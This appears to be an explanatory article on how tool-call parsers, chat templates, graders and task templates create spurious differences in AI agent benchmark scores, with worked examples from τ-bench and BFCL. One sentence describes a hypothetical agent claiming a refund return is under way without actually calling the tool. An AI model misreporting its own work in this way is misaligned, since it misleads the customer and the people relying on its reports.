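# How output parsing and fixed task templates distort the scores of AI agent benchmarks

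## How an agent's output becomes a benchmark score

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for testing AI agents, plus the software that runs an agent on each task and decides whether it succeeded. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop in which it can call tools, such as a search function or a booking system, receive the results, and act again. The benchmark score is usually the share of tasks the agent passed. Developers and researchers use these scores to track progress and choose between models.

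Programs do most of the scoring. They extract the relevant part of a model's output and compare it with a reference stored in advance. This is fast and repeatable, but a comma, a currency sign or the wording of a request can change the score. A spurious signal is a difference in score that comes from format, phrasing or the scoring program's behaviour, with no matching difference in ability. Such signals can enter at several points, which are easiest to see by following one task from start to finish.

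### One task, from request to verdict

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline. In an invented task that follows its design, a customer wants to return a desk lamp from order 4417, receive the refund on a gift card, and know how much it will be.

Before any agent runs, the benchmark's developers prepare a database of orders, a written shop policy and a set of tools, which are Python functions that read or change the database. They also write a task record that the agent never sees. It contains an instruction for the simulated customer (played by a second language model) and a reference trajectory, which is the set of tool calls that would complete the task correctly. In this example, the trajectory is a single call to return the lamp. The record also contains the text "38.50", which the agent has to tell the customer.

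The run begins when the simulated customer writes that she wants to return a lamp. The software around the model, called the harness or scaffold, then takes over. It consists of the prompts, the loop, the tool interface and the memory. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, treats any test of "an agent" as a test of the harness and model together. The harness puts the policy, the tool descriptions and the customer's message into a chat template, the fixed text layout used for a given model's input.

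What comes back is text. Hugging Face's *Tool use*, the documentation of a widely used software library, makes the point that a model cannot run a tool itself and can only request that one be run. Suppose that the model has looked up the order and the customer has agreed to the return. It now writes a marker that opens a tool call, then a line such as

`{"name": "return_items", "arguments": {"order": "4417", "items": ["82"], "refund_to": "gift_card_3"}}`

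and then a closing marker. A parser, which is code that reads the raw text and extracts a tool call from it, has to find this line and turn it into a function name and argument values.

Some models write such a request in JSON, as above, while others write a line of Python or wrap the call in their own tags. vLLM's *Tool Calling*, the manual of a popular program for running open models, lists more than twenty parsers for different model families, and the person who starts the program selects one. In the "auto" setting, the model writes freely and the parser tries to extract calls from the text, so arguments may be malformed. Other settings force the output to fit the tool's definition as the model generates it, but they guarantee only a call that a parser can read, "not a high-quality one". If the parser does not recognise a call, the program can treat the line about the lamp as ordinary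 conversation, and no tool runs.

In the good case, the harness executes the function. The order's status in the database changes from "delivered" to "return requested", the function returns a confirmation, and the harness adds that confirmation to the conversation. The model tells the customer that she will get $38.50 back. She has no more questions, and the run ends.

The grader is the program or model that decides whether a run passes. Here it checks whether the final database is identical to the one the reference trajectory would leave, and whether the agent's messages contain "38.50". Each check yields 0 or 1, and Yao and colleagues multiply the two results, so the run passes only if both checks succeed. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

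Small changes to this example change the result. An agent that tells the customer the return is under way without having called the tool rightly fails. Anthropic draws this distinction between the transcript, where an agent may say it has booked a flight, and the outcome, which is whether a reservation exists. An agent that does everything right but writes "$38.5" wrongly fails (a false fail), because its message does not contain the stored text. An agent that returns the lamp without asking for the confirmation the policy requires wrongly passes (a false pass), because the database ends up the same. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this last gap and say a full reward may be necessary but is not sufficient for success.

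### Kinds of grader

String matching compares the agent's answer with a stored reference answer. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of tasks on self-hosted websites, uses both common forms. The strict form accepts only an answer identical to the reference, while the loose form accepts any answer that contains it. Strict matching rejects answers that differ from the reference in harmless ways (Anthropic found a grader that rejected "96.12" because its reference answer was "96.124991…"), and loose matching ignores whatever else the answer contains.

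Call comparison scores an agent on the tool calls it makes. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) splits the model's call into function name and arguments and checks these against a reference. *Notation Matters* (2026), a study of data formats in agent systems, says this method avoids the cost and variance of using a language model as grader, and rates BFCL the most reproducible of the four benchmarks in the study.

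State matching compares the final state of the database or file system with the state that the reference trajectory would produce, regardless of the steps the agent took. *WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of office tasks, gives an example in which an agent has to create a task on a board called "Front end". The agent writes "Front End", receives an error message with the correct name, and repeats the call properly. State matching passes this run, although a grader that compares calls could fail it for the extra call.

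An LLM judge is a language model that reads the agent's answer, usually alongside a reference answer, and gives a verdict. Zhou and colleagues use one when answers can take many forms, so that "2h58min" and "2:58" both count. However, the verdicts can vary between runs, and someone has to check them against human graders, as Anthropic advises.

Many benchmarks mix these methods. The lamp task already combines state matching with string matching.

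### Two senses of "task template"

A task template is a fixed wording, script or pattern that benchmark authors use to make tasks. The term covers two rather different things, and neither is related to the chat template.

Sometimes a fixed task template means the only wording or script in which a task exists. Yao and colleagues wrote a single instruction for each of their tasks, tried it out with an agent, and edited it until they were confident that it allowed only one final database state. Testing with one script does not measure whether an agent would do equally well if the customer worded the same request differently.

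The term can also mean a pattern with slots that generates many tasks. In one WebArena pattern, the agent must create an account on one site identical to the user's account on another, and the slots are the names of the two sites. Zhou and colleagues made WebArena's 812 tasks from 241 such patterns. Styles and colleagues made 690 tasks, ten from each of 69 patterns, and varied the wording so that tasks come in three phrasings. *MobileGym* (2026), a simulated phone environment, produced over 27,000 distinct tasks from 416 patterns by varying the wording, the slot values and the state of the apps.

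A faulty script spoils one task, which is worth two percentage points in τ-bench's 50-task airline set, while a faulty pattern in WorkBench spoils ten tasks, worth about 1.4 points in total. Tasks from the same pattern are also not fully independent. An agent that misreads the pattern's phrasing may well fail all ten, and it would be a mistake to count those failures as ten separate findings about its ability.

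### Task validity and outcome validity

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions for a sound benchmark and organises its Agentic Benchmark Checklist around them. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task targets. Outcome validity means that the grader gives a positive result if and only if the agent completed the task.

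Task validity fails when a capable agent cannot succeed, for example because a tool is broken, or when a shortcut lets an incapable agent succeed. Outcome validity fails whenever the evaluation marks a successful attempt as failed or a failed attempt as successful.

Parsers can damage either task validity or outcome validity, depending on where they sit. If the parser in the harness misses the call to return the lamp, the database doesn't change and the grader correctly reports that the lamp wasn't returned. The verdict is accurate, but task validity has failed because the model had the ability and could not show it. Many benchmarks have another parser inside the grader, which extracts the final answer from the agent's last message. If that parser misses a correct answer, the agent has done the task but the verdict is wrong. Zhu, Jin and colleagues therefore treat hidden assumptions about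 answer format, for example that an answer begins with "Answer:", as a threat to outcome validity.

Following a format is arguably a useful ability in itself. The same paper treats an agent as having failed if it ignores a format stated in the task. Anthropic similarly asks that everything the grader checks be clear from the task description. The lamp task's instructions did not specify two decimals, so marking "$38.5" wrong is a fault of the benchmark. Cases are harder to judge when the instructions do specify a format and the score mostly measures compliance with it. Such a score may be accurate but still be a poor guide to how well a model serves customers.

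### What grading errors do to a score

Let *s* be the true success rate, *a* the false-pass rate (the share of failed runs that the grader passes) and *b* the false-fail rate (the share of successful runs that it fails). Successful runs contribute *s*(1 − *b*) to the score and failed runs contribute (1 − *s*)*a*, so

observed rate = *s*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *s*)*a*.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives this result for LLM judges, but it holds for any grader that returns pass or fail. It also covers calls lost in the harness, as long as *s* is the rate at which the model would succeed with a parser that suits it.

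Take two models that both truly succeed on 60% of tasks, with *a* = 0.02 for both. One writes its answers in the style that the grader expects and has *b* = 0.05. The other favours a different style and has *b* = 0.20. The observed rates are

0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.578

0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.488

On a leaderboard this looks like a clear lead of nine points, and none of it is ability.

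If the error rates were the same for every model, the scores would be less misleading. The formula can be rewritten as *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*s*, so the grader would multiply every true difference by 1 − *a* − *b*. With *a* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.20 for every model, a true gap of ten points appears as 7.8. The models stay in the correct order as long as *a* and *b* add up to less than one, ignoring the noise of a finite test. When error rates differ between models, the order can change. In the example, the model with *b* = 0.20 would need a true success rate of about 0.72 to match the score of a rival whose true rate is 0.60. If its true rate falls between those two figures, it ranks lower despite being the better model.

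*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind in real data, though from an exam rather than an agent benchmark. On the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, the model Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two LLM judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. The quantity 1 − *a* − *b*, known as Youden's J, is zero when a judge's verdicts carry no information. It was 0.38 and 0.53 for the two judges on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's.

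If *a* and *b* are known, subtracting *a* from the observed rate and dividing by 1 − *a* − *b* gives the true rate. For the lower-scoring model above, this is 0.468 / 0.78 = 0.60. Lee and colleagues trace this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for screening tests, and estimate the two error rates from a sample that humans have also graded. That sample has to represent the model being scored. When Fiedler applied one shared pair of error rates to both models in the biology comparison, the estimates moved further from the truth, to 33.0 and 21.8 points in the wrong direction.

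The balance between the two errors also shifts as agents improve. False passes can only come from failed runs and false fails only from successful ones, so weak agents tend to score too high and strong agents too low. With *a* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.05, about 7% of the reported failures are false fails for an agent that truly succeeds 60% of the time. For an agent that succeeds 95% of the time, the share is nearly half. An unchanged grader that was adequate for earlier models can therefore become the main source of reported failures.

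### Why agents are more exposed

Researchers knew before 2025 that format could change scores on tests without tools. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) found that changing only the formatting of prompts could change LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 points. Formats that suited one model often did not suit another.

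Part of that sensitivity may have come from the grading. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, posed the same questions in twelve wordings to newer models. When four open models were graded on the science test ARC-Challenge by the probability they assigned to each answer option, the average rank correlation between wordings was 0.30. It was 0.92 when an LLM judge graded their written answers. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based grader that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge's. These results show that a rigid grader can easily make a model seem inconsistent, but they do not show that the 2023 result was a grading error, since the models were different.

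An exam question involves one prompt and one answer. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, list what an agent adds to this:

- **Prompts.** BFCL's prompt runs to about 200 words and fixes only an output format. The general-purpose harness smolagents uses about 2,000, with worked examples and a planning procedure.
- **Memory.** The harness decides which parts of a long conversation to keep once it no longer fits into the model's input.
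- **Tool definitions.** Providers accept different function names and argument types, so the same tool may need a different description for each model.
- **Parsing.** A strict parser rejects a call with a stray comma, and a permissive one repairs it and carries on.
- **Environment.** Live websites change between one run and the next.

These faults do more damage on long tasks, because each action is another chance for one to occur. Some WorkBench tasks need twelve actions. If a parser loses 2% of calls at random and a lost call ends the run, a flawless agent completes a twelve-call task only 78% of the time. A harness that reports the parsing error and lets the model try again would lose far fewer runs, so two teams using different harnesses could also publish different scores for the same model on the same tasks.

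## The same model scored 0.00 and 0.96: mismatched tool-call parsers

A parser that does not fit the model can lose every tool call, giving a score of zero to a model that called nearly every function correctly. Wang and Sang (2026) measured such a case in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, running the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on the same BFCL tasks under two serving configurations. On the simple_python tasks, its official score was 0.00 under one configuration and 0.96 under the other. The model's weights, the sampling settings and the grader were the same both times.

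### How a server loses a call without reporting an error

A serving program such as vLLM, which Wang and Sang used, fills in the chat template and parses the model's reply. It puts any tool call the parser finds in a field named `tool_calls`. If the parser finds none, the whole text goes into the ordinary message field and `tool_calls` is an empty list.

A model's developer ships the template with the model's files, but whoever starts the server chooses the parser, and the right one is not always easy to find. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) lists the parser used for each model tested on BFCL, but its authors could not find out what style of call the Velvet family of models was trained to write.

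A parser recognises a call by its envelope, which is the set of markers around it. Suppose a model wants to look up order 4417 from the lamp example. It could write the same request in two envelopes:

| Text before the request | The request | Text after the request | What the Hermes parser returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opening tool-call tag | `{"name": "get_order", "arguments": {"order": "4417"}}` | A closing tool-call tag | One call to `get_order` |
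| Three backticks and the word "json" | `{"name": "get_order", "arguments": {"order": "4417"}}` | Three backticks | An empty list |

Hermes is one of vLLM's standard parsers. It searches for the tags and reads JSON only between them, so it never reads the request in the second row. The parser is following its own rules, so it raises no error, and the server returns the usual success status code. The harness receives the same empty list it would receive if the model had made no tool call.

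Other mismatches produce explicit errors, which are easier to notice than an empty list. When Wang and Sang tried Mistral-7B in four configurations, the server rejected some requests with an error in all four, and they left the model out of their comparisons.

### Swapping the template and the parser

Wang and Sang took their first configuration from vLLM's manual, which lists the Hermes parser for the Qwen2.5 family. The manual does not separately discuss Qwen2.5-Coder, the programming variant, which tends to put its tool calls in a code block, as in the second row above. A user had described the mismatch on vLLM's issue tracker in January 2026 and requested a dedicated parser, but the request was closed as "not planned". The second configuration uses a parser and a matching template that this user published. The template's worked examples put each call inside a tag that differs from the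 Hermes tag, and the parser searches for that tag.

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark as a test of whether a model can call functions in response to a user's request. The simple_python tasks each require a single call. The multi_turn_base tasks are multi-turn conversations in which the model works with simulated systems, such as a file system or a trading account. Wang and Sang used 100 tasks of each kind. With the dedicated template and parser, the score on multi_turn_base rose from 0.00 to 0.19.

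Under the Hermes configuration, the server reported no calls in the model's first responses to all 200 tasks, and no errors. Yet 166 of those responses contained a JSON object that named one of the available tools and gave arguments for it. To find out which component was responsible, Wang and Sang ran all four combinations of template and parser and counted the first responses from which the server extracted a call:

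| | Standard template | Dedicated template |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes parser | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Dedicated parser | 0 of 200 | 196 of 200 |

With the standard template, the model writes code blocks, which neither parser recognises. With the dedicated template, it writes the new tag, which only the dedicated parser recognises. An engineer who changed only the template or only the parser would still see a score of zero, and could reasonably conclude that the model could not call tools.

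The dedicated template also shows the model examples of good calls, so some of the improvement might have come from better calls. To check, Wang and Sang went back to the 100 simple_python responses that had scored 0.00 and wrote a program to scan them for JSON containing a function name and arguments. The program had no access to the correct answers and did not repair malformed JSON. It recovered calls from 97 of the 100 responses, and 92 responses passed BFCL's official checker. The original responses therefore already contained most of the correct calls needed to score 0.96. In the earlier formula, the Hermes configuration had a false-fail rate *b* of 1 on these tasks, which gives a score of zero regardless of the true success rate *s*.

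A program that accepts any JSON resembling a call could also count JSON that the model wrote only as an example, and Wang and Sang do not recommend theirs as a general parser. Rescoring also doesn't work for multi-turn conversations, because an executed call would have changed what the model saw next, so the multi-turn figures come from new runs. The agent carried out at least one call in 98 of the 100 new conversations and succeeded in 19. The score of 0.19 is still low, but the runs show that the model can call tools and seldom finishes the job, which an evaluator could not have learned from a score of 0.00.

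Wang and Sang also replayed 4,254 stored first responses through vLLM's parsing rules and found none that the server had wrongly rejected. The parser had no bug, so testing it alone would not have revealed the mismatch.

The same pattern appears with other models and parsers. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) compared 140 combinations of model, task and required output format, and found a correlation of 0.825 between accuracy and the share of outputs that a program could read. When the required format was JSON, Phi-4 opened 85.3% of its outputs with a code fence. Only 2.8% of its outputs were machine-readable, and its accuracy was 0.7%. The choice of format barely affected Qwen-2.5-72B. Wang and Sang also cite a study of security logs by Garware and Zisad, in which parsing the same text differently moved measured accuracy from 0% to 76%.

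### The undercount grows with model size

Wang and Sang next tested five sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 100 programming problems. The models had one tool, `run_tests`, which runs code against a set of tests and returns the result. Under the Hermes configuration, the server reported no calls at any size. The researchers then counted the responses containing text that looked like a call to `run_tests`, and repeated the count on 300 randomly chosen problems. They also ran the general-purpose Qwen2.5-Instruct models with the same template and parser.

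| Model size (billions of parameters) | Coder: calls reported by the server, per 100 | Coder: unparsed calls, first 100 problems | Coder: unparsed calls per 100, random 300 problems | Instruct: calls reported by the server, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| 7 | 0 | 21 | 30 | 63 |
| 14 | 0 | 36 | 40 | 77 |
| 32 | 0 | 80 | 81 | 88 |

The server recorded no tool calls from the Coder models at any size. In their raw text, however, the largest model attempted a call on most problems and the smallest on none. The parser mismatch therefore hid how tool use varied with model size, and it undercounted the largest model's calls the most.

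The counts of unparsed calls are approximate because they come from a search pattern. People checked 40 of the flagged responses and agreed with 36, and at that rate the count of 80 would drop to about 72. The search may also have missed some calls, since the stored text stopped at 4,000 characters and 18 of the 100 responses from the largest model reached that limit.

Model size alone does not cause the loss. Wang and Sang also ran four models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, from the newer Qwen3 family, whose envelope matches the Hermes parser. The server extracted between 44 and 97 calls per 100 problems, and at most two per 100 went unparsed. The rising undercount was observed in only one family of models under one mismatch, so it may not hold elsewhere.

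A developer who sees no tool calls might tell the model more firmly to use the tool. Wang and Sang tried this on the smallest Coder model, replacing an optional instruction with a mandatory one. The server still accepted no calls, and the model solved only 15 of 100 problems, down from 31, which made it look both unwilling to use the tool and incapable of solving the problems.

### What restoring the calls did not improve

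On BFCL's single-call tasks, the tool call itself is the graded answer, so recovering the calls restores the score. The benefit is much less clear when the score depends on what the agent achieves with its tools.

Wang and Sang ran the 7-billion-parameter Coder model on all 115 retail tasks of τ-bench. Under the Hermes configuration, 789 of the model's messages contained text that looked like a tool call, but the server extracted no calls from them. With the dedicated template and parser, the agent executed 636 calls across 103 tasks. The number of solved tasks rose only from 7 to 10, as some τ-bench tasks can be solved without calling any tool. If the repair had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about a quarter of the time (p = 0.25). The simulated customer was also a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, so the totals are not comparable with published τ-bench scores.

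The repair also increased the number of programming problems solved, from 53 to 62 out of 100 and from 160 to 178 in the larger sample of 300. Neither gain was statistically significant after Wang and Sang corrected for multiple comparisons.

A mismatched parser can also affect training. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, and if its tool calls never run, it gets no results from them to learn from. Wang and Sang trained the 7-billion-parameter Coder model twice for 150 steps, changing only the parser in the training software. With the mismatched parser, the software executed 10 tool calls, although 8,689 of the model's outputs contained text formatted like a tool call. With the matching parser, it executed 16,844.

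The choice of parser during training made no detectable difference to what the model could do afterwards. In a test that ran its code automatically, the model solved 430 of 542 held-out programming problems before training, 430 after training with the mismatched parser, and 427 after training with the matching one. In a second test, where the model decided whether to call the tool, it solved 239 before training and 248 after training with either parser. Each parser had only one training run, which adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. A longer or larger run might well turn out differently.

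### Enforcing the schema for Llama

Llama-3.1-8B made a different kind of error on the same 100 programming problems. The server could read its calls, but 23 of them named a tool that did not exist. When asked to write a function called `can_form_word`, for instance, the model would try to call `can_form_word` as a tool instead of writing the function and sending the code to `run_tests`.

Wang and Sang tried several remedies. The official Llama chat template and a longer tool description with an explicit warning each left 22 wrong calls. Asking the model to write out its reasoning first increased the number to 59. They then kept the official template and turned on schema enforcement, which makes the server block any text that would violate the tool's definition as the model generates it. Wrong calls fell from 22 to 0, the number of problems on which a valid call ran rose from 73 to 97, and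 the number solved rose from 44 to 61. The increase in solved problems remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Llama's lower score is less clearly a measurement error. Qwen2.5-Coder had written correct calls that the server failed to extract, whereas Llama had written wrong calls, which the setting prevented. The scores of 44 and 61 are both accurate for the configurations that produced them. Which one better describes Llama depends on whether a model should have to produce valid calls without help.

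### Is producing the required format part of the ability?

An agent is useless to the software around it if that software cannot read its requests, whatever their content. Zhu and colleagues count ignoring a stated format as a true failure. By that standard, the score of 0.00 is harder to dismiss. Qwen2.5-Coder inherited its standard template from the general Qwen2.5 models. That template specifies the tags that the Hermes parser needs, but the model left them out. Wang and Sang point out that inspecting the template would wrongly suggest that the model and the parser are compatible.

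Some format errors would cause trouble in almost any system. Of the 100 responses from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct model, 33 had the right tags but contained invalid JSON, usually because the model had not escaped quotation marks or line breaks inside Python code. A more tolerant parser might repair the JSON, but the repair could be wrong.

However, many required formats are arbitrary, and a sentence or two of instruction can be enough to teach them. *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling* (Chen, Chen and Kong, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to find a greatest common divisor. The model picks the right function and numbers but labels them `function_name` and `parameters`. The scorer marks the call wrong because it requires the labels `name` and `arguments`.

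Chen and colleagues then added a short prompt that described the expected layout and gave no advice on choosing tools. On 300 BFCL tasks, Qwen3-8B gained 21.3 points, from 58.0% to 79.3%, and Llama-3.1-70B gained 65.0 points. A longer prompt of problem-solving advice, drawn from a stronger model's successful runs, gave the same Llama model only 1.0 point. Its low starting score evidently had much more to do with layout than with choosing tools. However, Qwen3-32B lost 8.0 points with the layout prompt.

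Skill at one benchmark's format also does not carry over to the next. API-Bank, another test of function calling, expects calls in square brackets. When Chen and colleagues gave models the BFCL layout instructions on API-Bank, scores fell by 19.4 to 54.8 points. They describe format compliance as a useful engineering capability, but they object to treating a gain in compliance as evidence that a model has got better at solving tasks.

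The choice of format can reverse the order of two models. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 309 tasks from BFCL V4, once with ordinary JSON calls and once with calls written as Python code. GPT-4.1 scored 81.9% with JSON and 62.1% with code, while GPT-5.6-Sol scored 72.2% and 82.8%. GPT-4.1 was almost ten points ahead with JSON but more than twenty behind with code. Each score has a margin of error of about five points. Eleven of the 14 models did at least as well with code as with JSON, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.8% with both.

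GPT-4.1's score dropped because of a small formatting error. When a script needed more than one line, the model wrote the characters `\n` instead of an actual line break, and Python rejected the script. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the same. This is a real defect because the code does not run, but it does not show whether the model had chosen the right function.

If a program with no access to the answer could recover the request from the text without guessing, the model has specified the action completely, and it is reasonable to attribute a zero to the choice of parser or scorer. Wang and Sang's extraction program recovered the request from 97 of the 100 Qwen2.5-Coder responses, and renaming `function_name` to `name` takes no guessing either. Invalid JSON and calls to nonexistent tools fail this test, so it is fair to count them against the model. A company choosing a model for an existing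 system may still prefer the strict score, because it needs to know what will work with its current parser.

#### Letting models name tools in plain language

If strict formats hold models back, removing them should help. Johnson, Pain and West (2025), in *Natural Language Tools*, replaced JSON calls with a list in which the model writes YES or NO after the name of each available tool. They tested ten models on 16 invented messages to a music venue's customer service and 16 to a mental-health assistant. A response counted as correct only if it selected exactly the right set of tools. Average accuracy rose from 69.1% with JSON to 87.5% with the list, and all ten models improved.

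The gain may not come entirely from removing JSON. The model must also decide on every tool in the list, is told to think first, and chooses tools in a separate step from answering the user. Any of these changes could improve accuracy by itself. The tools in the experiment also took no arguments, so the models never had to supply values such as an order number or a date, for which a structured format is most useful. A parser is still needed to find each YES and NO in the text.

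Somma, Plante and Premji repeated the experiment in July 2026 with their own code and 14 models (*The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools*, 2026). Average accuracy rose from 47.4% with JSON to 62.3% with the list, and 11 of the 14 models improved. Part of this gain comes from how they treated technical errors. They set accuracy to 0% where at least 70 of 80 trials ended in an error, which affected the JSON results of Mistral 7B and Qwen3-VL. Without this rule, the JSON average would have been 51.9% and the gain about ten points.

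Results for individual models were much less stable than the averages. Johnson and colleagues found a gain of more than 50 points for Kimi K2, but it lost 0.6 points in the replication. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from a gain of 12.2 points to a loss of 33.7, although its data in the replication were incomplete. GPT-5 gained 6.2 points in the original study and only 1.6 in the replication.

Such large differences are hard to explain if the format affects a model's thinking in a fixed way. Somma and colleagues accessed the models through different providers, so differences in how the servers handled JSON calls are one plausible cause. Both studies show that the interface affects the measured accuracy of tool selection, but neither tested how much of the effect comes from the difficulty of writing JSON and how much from faults in the software that reads it.

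*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers only weak support for the idea that output formats can hide what models know. The researchers could often identify the right tool from the internal state of Gemma and Llama models that had not been trained to follow instructions, even though these models wrote the calls poorly. But supplying the start of the JSON did not fix Gemma's calls. A separate program that saw only the user's request identified the tool about as well, so the internal state may just reflect the request's topic.

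### Format sensitivity in BFCL V4

BFCL's developers have recognised the issue. When Gorilla, the Berkeley project behind the benchmark, announced version 4 in July 2025, it listed an evaluation of format sensitivity alongside new tests of web search and memory. Gorilla's documentation for the software package, *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, names this evaluation and refers readers to a separate post, but does not describe its design or give results. According to an unofficial study guide by jonathanding, the leaderboard reports format sensitivity separately and does not count it towards the total score.

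Other versions of the benchmark may not test format sensitivity. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, the documentation for a version that runs in another evaluation program, mentions it in the overview, but none of the 22 sets of tasks listed there tests for it. Researchers who want to vary the format themselves are also limited in the multi-turn tests, because the evaluator accepts only Python-style calls. *Notation Matters* could therefore change the format of the tool descriptions that models read but not the format of the calls they wrote.

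## Correct tool calls marked wrong after a request is reworded: BFCL's single-turn tests

A correctly parsed tool call can still fail when the grader compares its argument values with a stored answer. In *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025) used a language model to reword 200 BFCL requests while keeping their meaning, and all nine models they tested lost accuracy. They attributed most of the loss to gaps in BFCL's lists of acceptable values. One list, for example, contained "Miami, Florida" but not "Miami, FL".

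### How BFCL checks a single call

Patil and colleagues say function calling had no standard benchmark before BFCL because varied, real functions were hard to collect and it was hard to tell when a call was valid. They took their functions and requests from experts and users. BFCL's first version had tests with one function and one call, tests with several functions to choose from, and tests that needed several calls at once. The second version added "live" tests contributed by companies and open-source developers, according to Gorilla's documentation, and the third added conversations.

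BFCL usually compares the structure of a call with a stored answer, without running the call or paying for an LLM judge. In a summary for general readers, Patil and colleagues say this makes grading quick and reliable and lets the benchmark scale to thousands of functions. Running every call would require a working copy of every function. In *Switchcraft*, Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) faced the same choice when building a program that sends each request to the cheapest model likely to get the tool call right. They ruled out running most of the calls because many of the functions were private services.

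The comparison uses a syntax tree, which breaks a line of code down into its parts. For a call such as `weather.humidity_forecast(location="Miami, Florida", days=7)`, the tree contains the function's name and a branch for each argument, with the argument's name and value. Meta's developers adapted the checker for Llama Stack, an open-source toolkit for AI applications, and their version shows the steps:

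1. The program removes line breaks, adds any missing outer brackets and parses the text as code. Output that is not valid code fails.
2. It checks the number of calls and the function's name. If the task needs several calls, they can come in any order.
3. It checks that the arguments are the expected ones and that each value has the right type. A whole number is acceptable where the function expects a decimal.
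4. It compares each value with a stored list of acceptable values, and the call passes only if every value matches an entry. The Llama Stack code first puts strings into a standard form, so some differences in typing do not matter.

BFCL also has tests in which none of the available functions fits and the model should make no call. The Llama Stack version counts output it cannot parse as making no call, so that output passes. A model that garbles every call would therefore get full marks on these tests and zero on the tests that require a call.

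The fourth step works well when a value has only one natural form. Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a UK government version of the benchmark, gives an example from a group of tests in which BFCL does run the call. A user asks for the odds of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls of a die that lands on six 60% of the time. The reference call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`, and there are few other ways to write those numbers. Places, dates and names are harder because someone has to think of all the acceptable spellings in advance.

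### A missing abbreviation

One of the original requests is "What is the humidity level in Miami,Florida in the upcoming 7 days?" The model should call `weather.humidity_forecast`, and the acceptable values for the location are "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL".

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor's reworded version is "How will the humidity levels change over the next seven days in Miami,FL?" Models then tend to copy the abbreviation and give the location as "Miami, FL". The checker marks the call wrong because this value matches none of the three accepted entries, even though it names the same city. Standardizing spaces and capitals doesn't help, since it can't turn "FL" into "Florida".

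The same list also accepts just "FL" as the location, although this names the whole state and is vaguer than the value the list rejects.

### Nine models and 200 reworded requests

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor of IBM Research took 200 tasks from one of BFCL's harder single-turn sets and had Llama3.1-70B reword the requests, with instructions to keep the meaning and the exact argument values. Many of the changes were to names of places and other entities. One author checked 50 rewordings by hand and found no change of meaning.

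They then ran nine models on three versions of the tasks: the original, the reworded request with the original tools, and the original request with extra tools. The accuracies below are theirs. The relative drop is the fall in accuracy divided by the original accuracy.

| Model | Original | Reworded request | Relative drop | Extra tools | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-70B | 0.965 | 0.825 | 14.5% | 0.925 | 4.1% |
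| Llama3.3-70B | 0.945 | 0.785 | 16.9% | 0.905 | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 0.965 | 0.835 | 13.5% | 0.950 | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.975 | 0.850 | 12.8% | 0.965 | 1.0% |
| Granite3.1-8B | 0.945 | 0.770 | 18.5% | 0.870 | 7.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.925 | 0.765 | 17.3% | 0.870 | 5.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.915 | 0.845 | 7.7% | 0.890 | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.925 | 0.765 | 17.3% | 0.870 | 5.9% |
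| o1-mini | 0.905 | 0.770 | 14.9% | 0.885 | 2.2% |

These drops agree with the paper's percentages to within a point, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the paper prints 11% and 2%. Haiku's three accuracies are identical to GPT-4o-mini's, so the error may be in the accuracies rather than the percentages. Ignoring that row is safest.

The rewording also changed the models' ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was eighth of nine on the original requests and second on the reworded ones. It went from three points behind Granite3.1-8B to 7.5 points ahead. With 200 tasks, each score has a margin of error of roughly three to six points, so many of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. Chance is much less likely to explain the overall drop, since every model's score fell.

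### How much of the drop comes from the grader

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor sorted the errors by type and found that 70% to 90% were mismatches in an argument value. They conclude that most of the failures come from the evaluation method, not from the models' sensitivity to wording.

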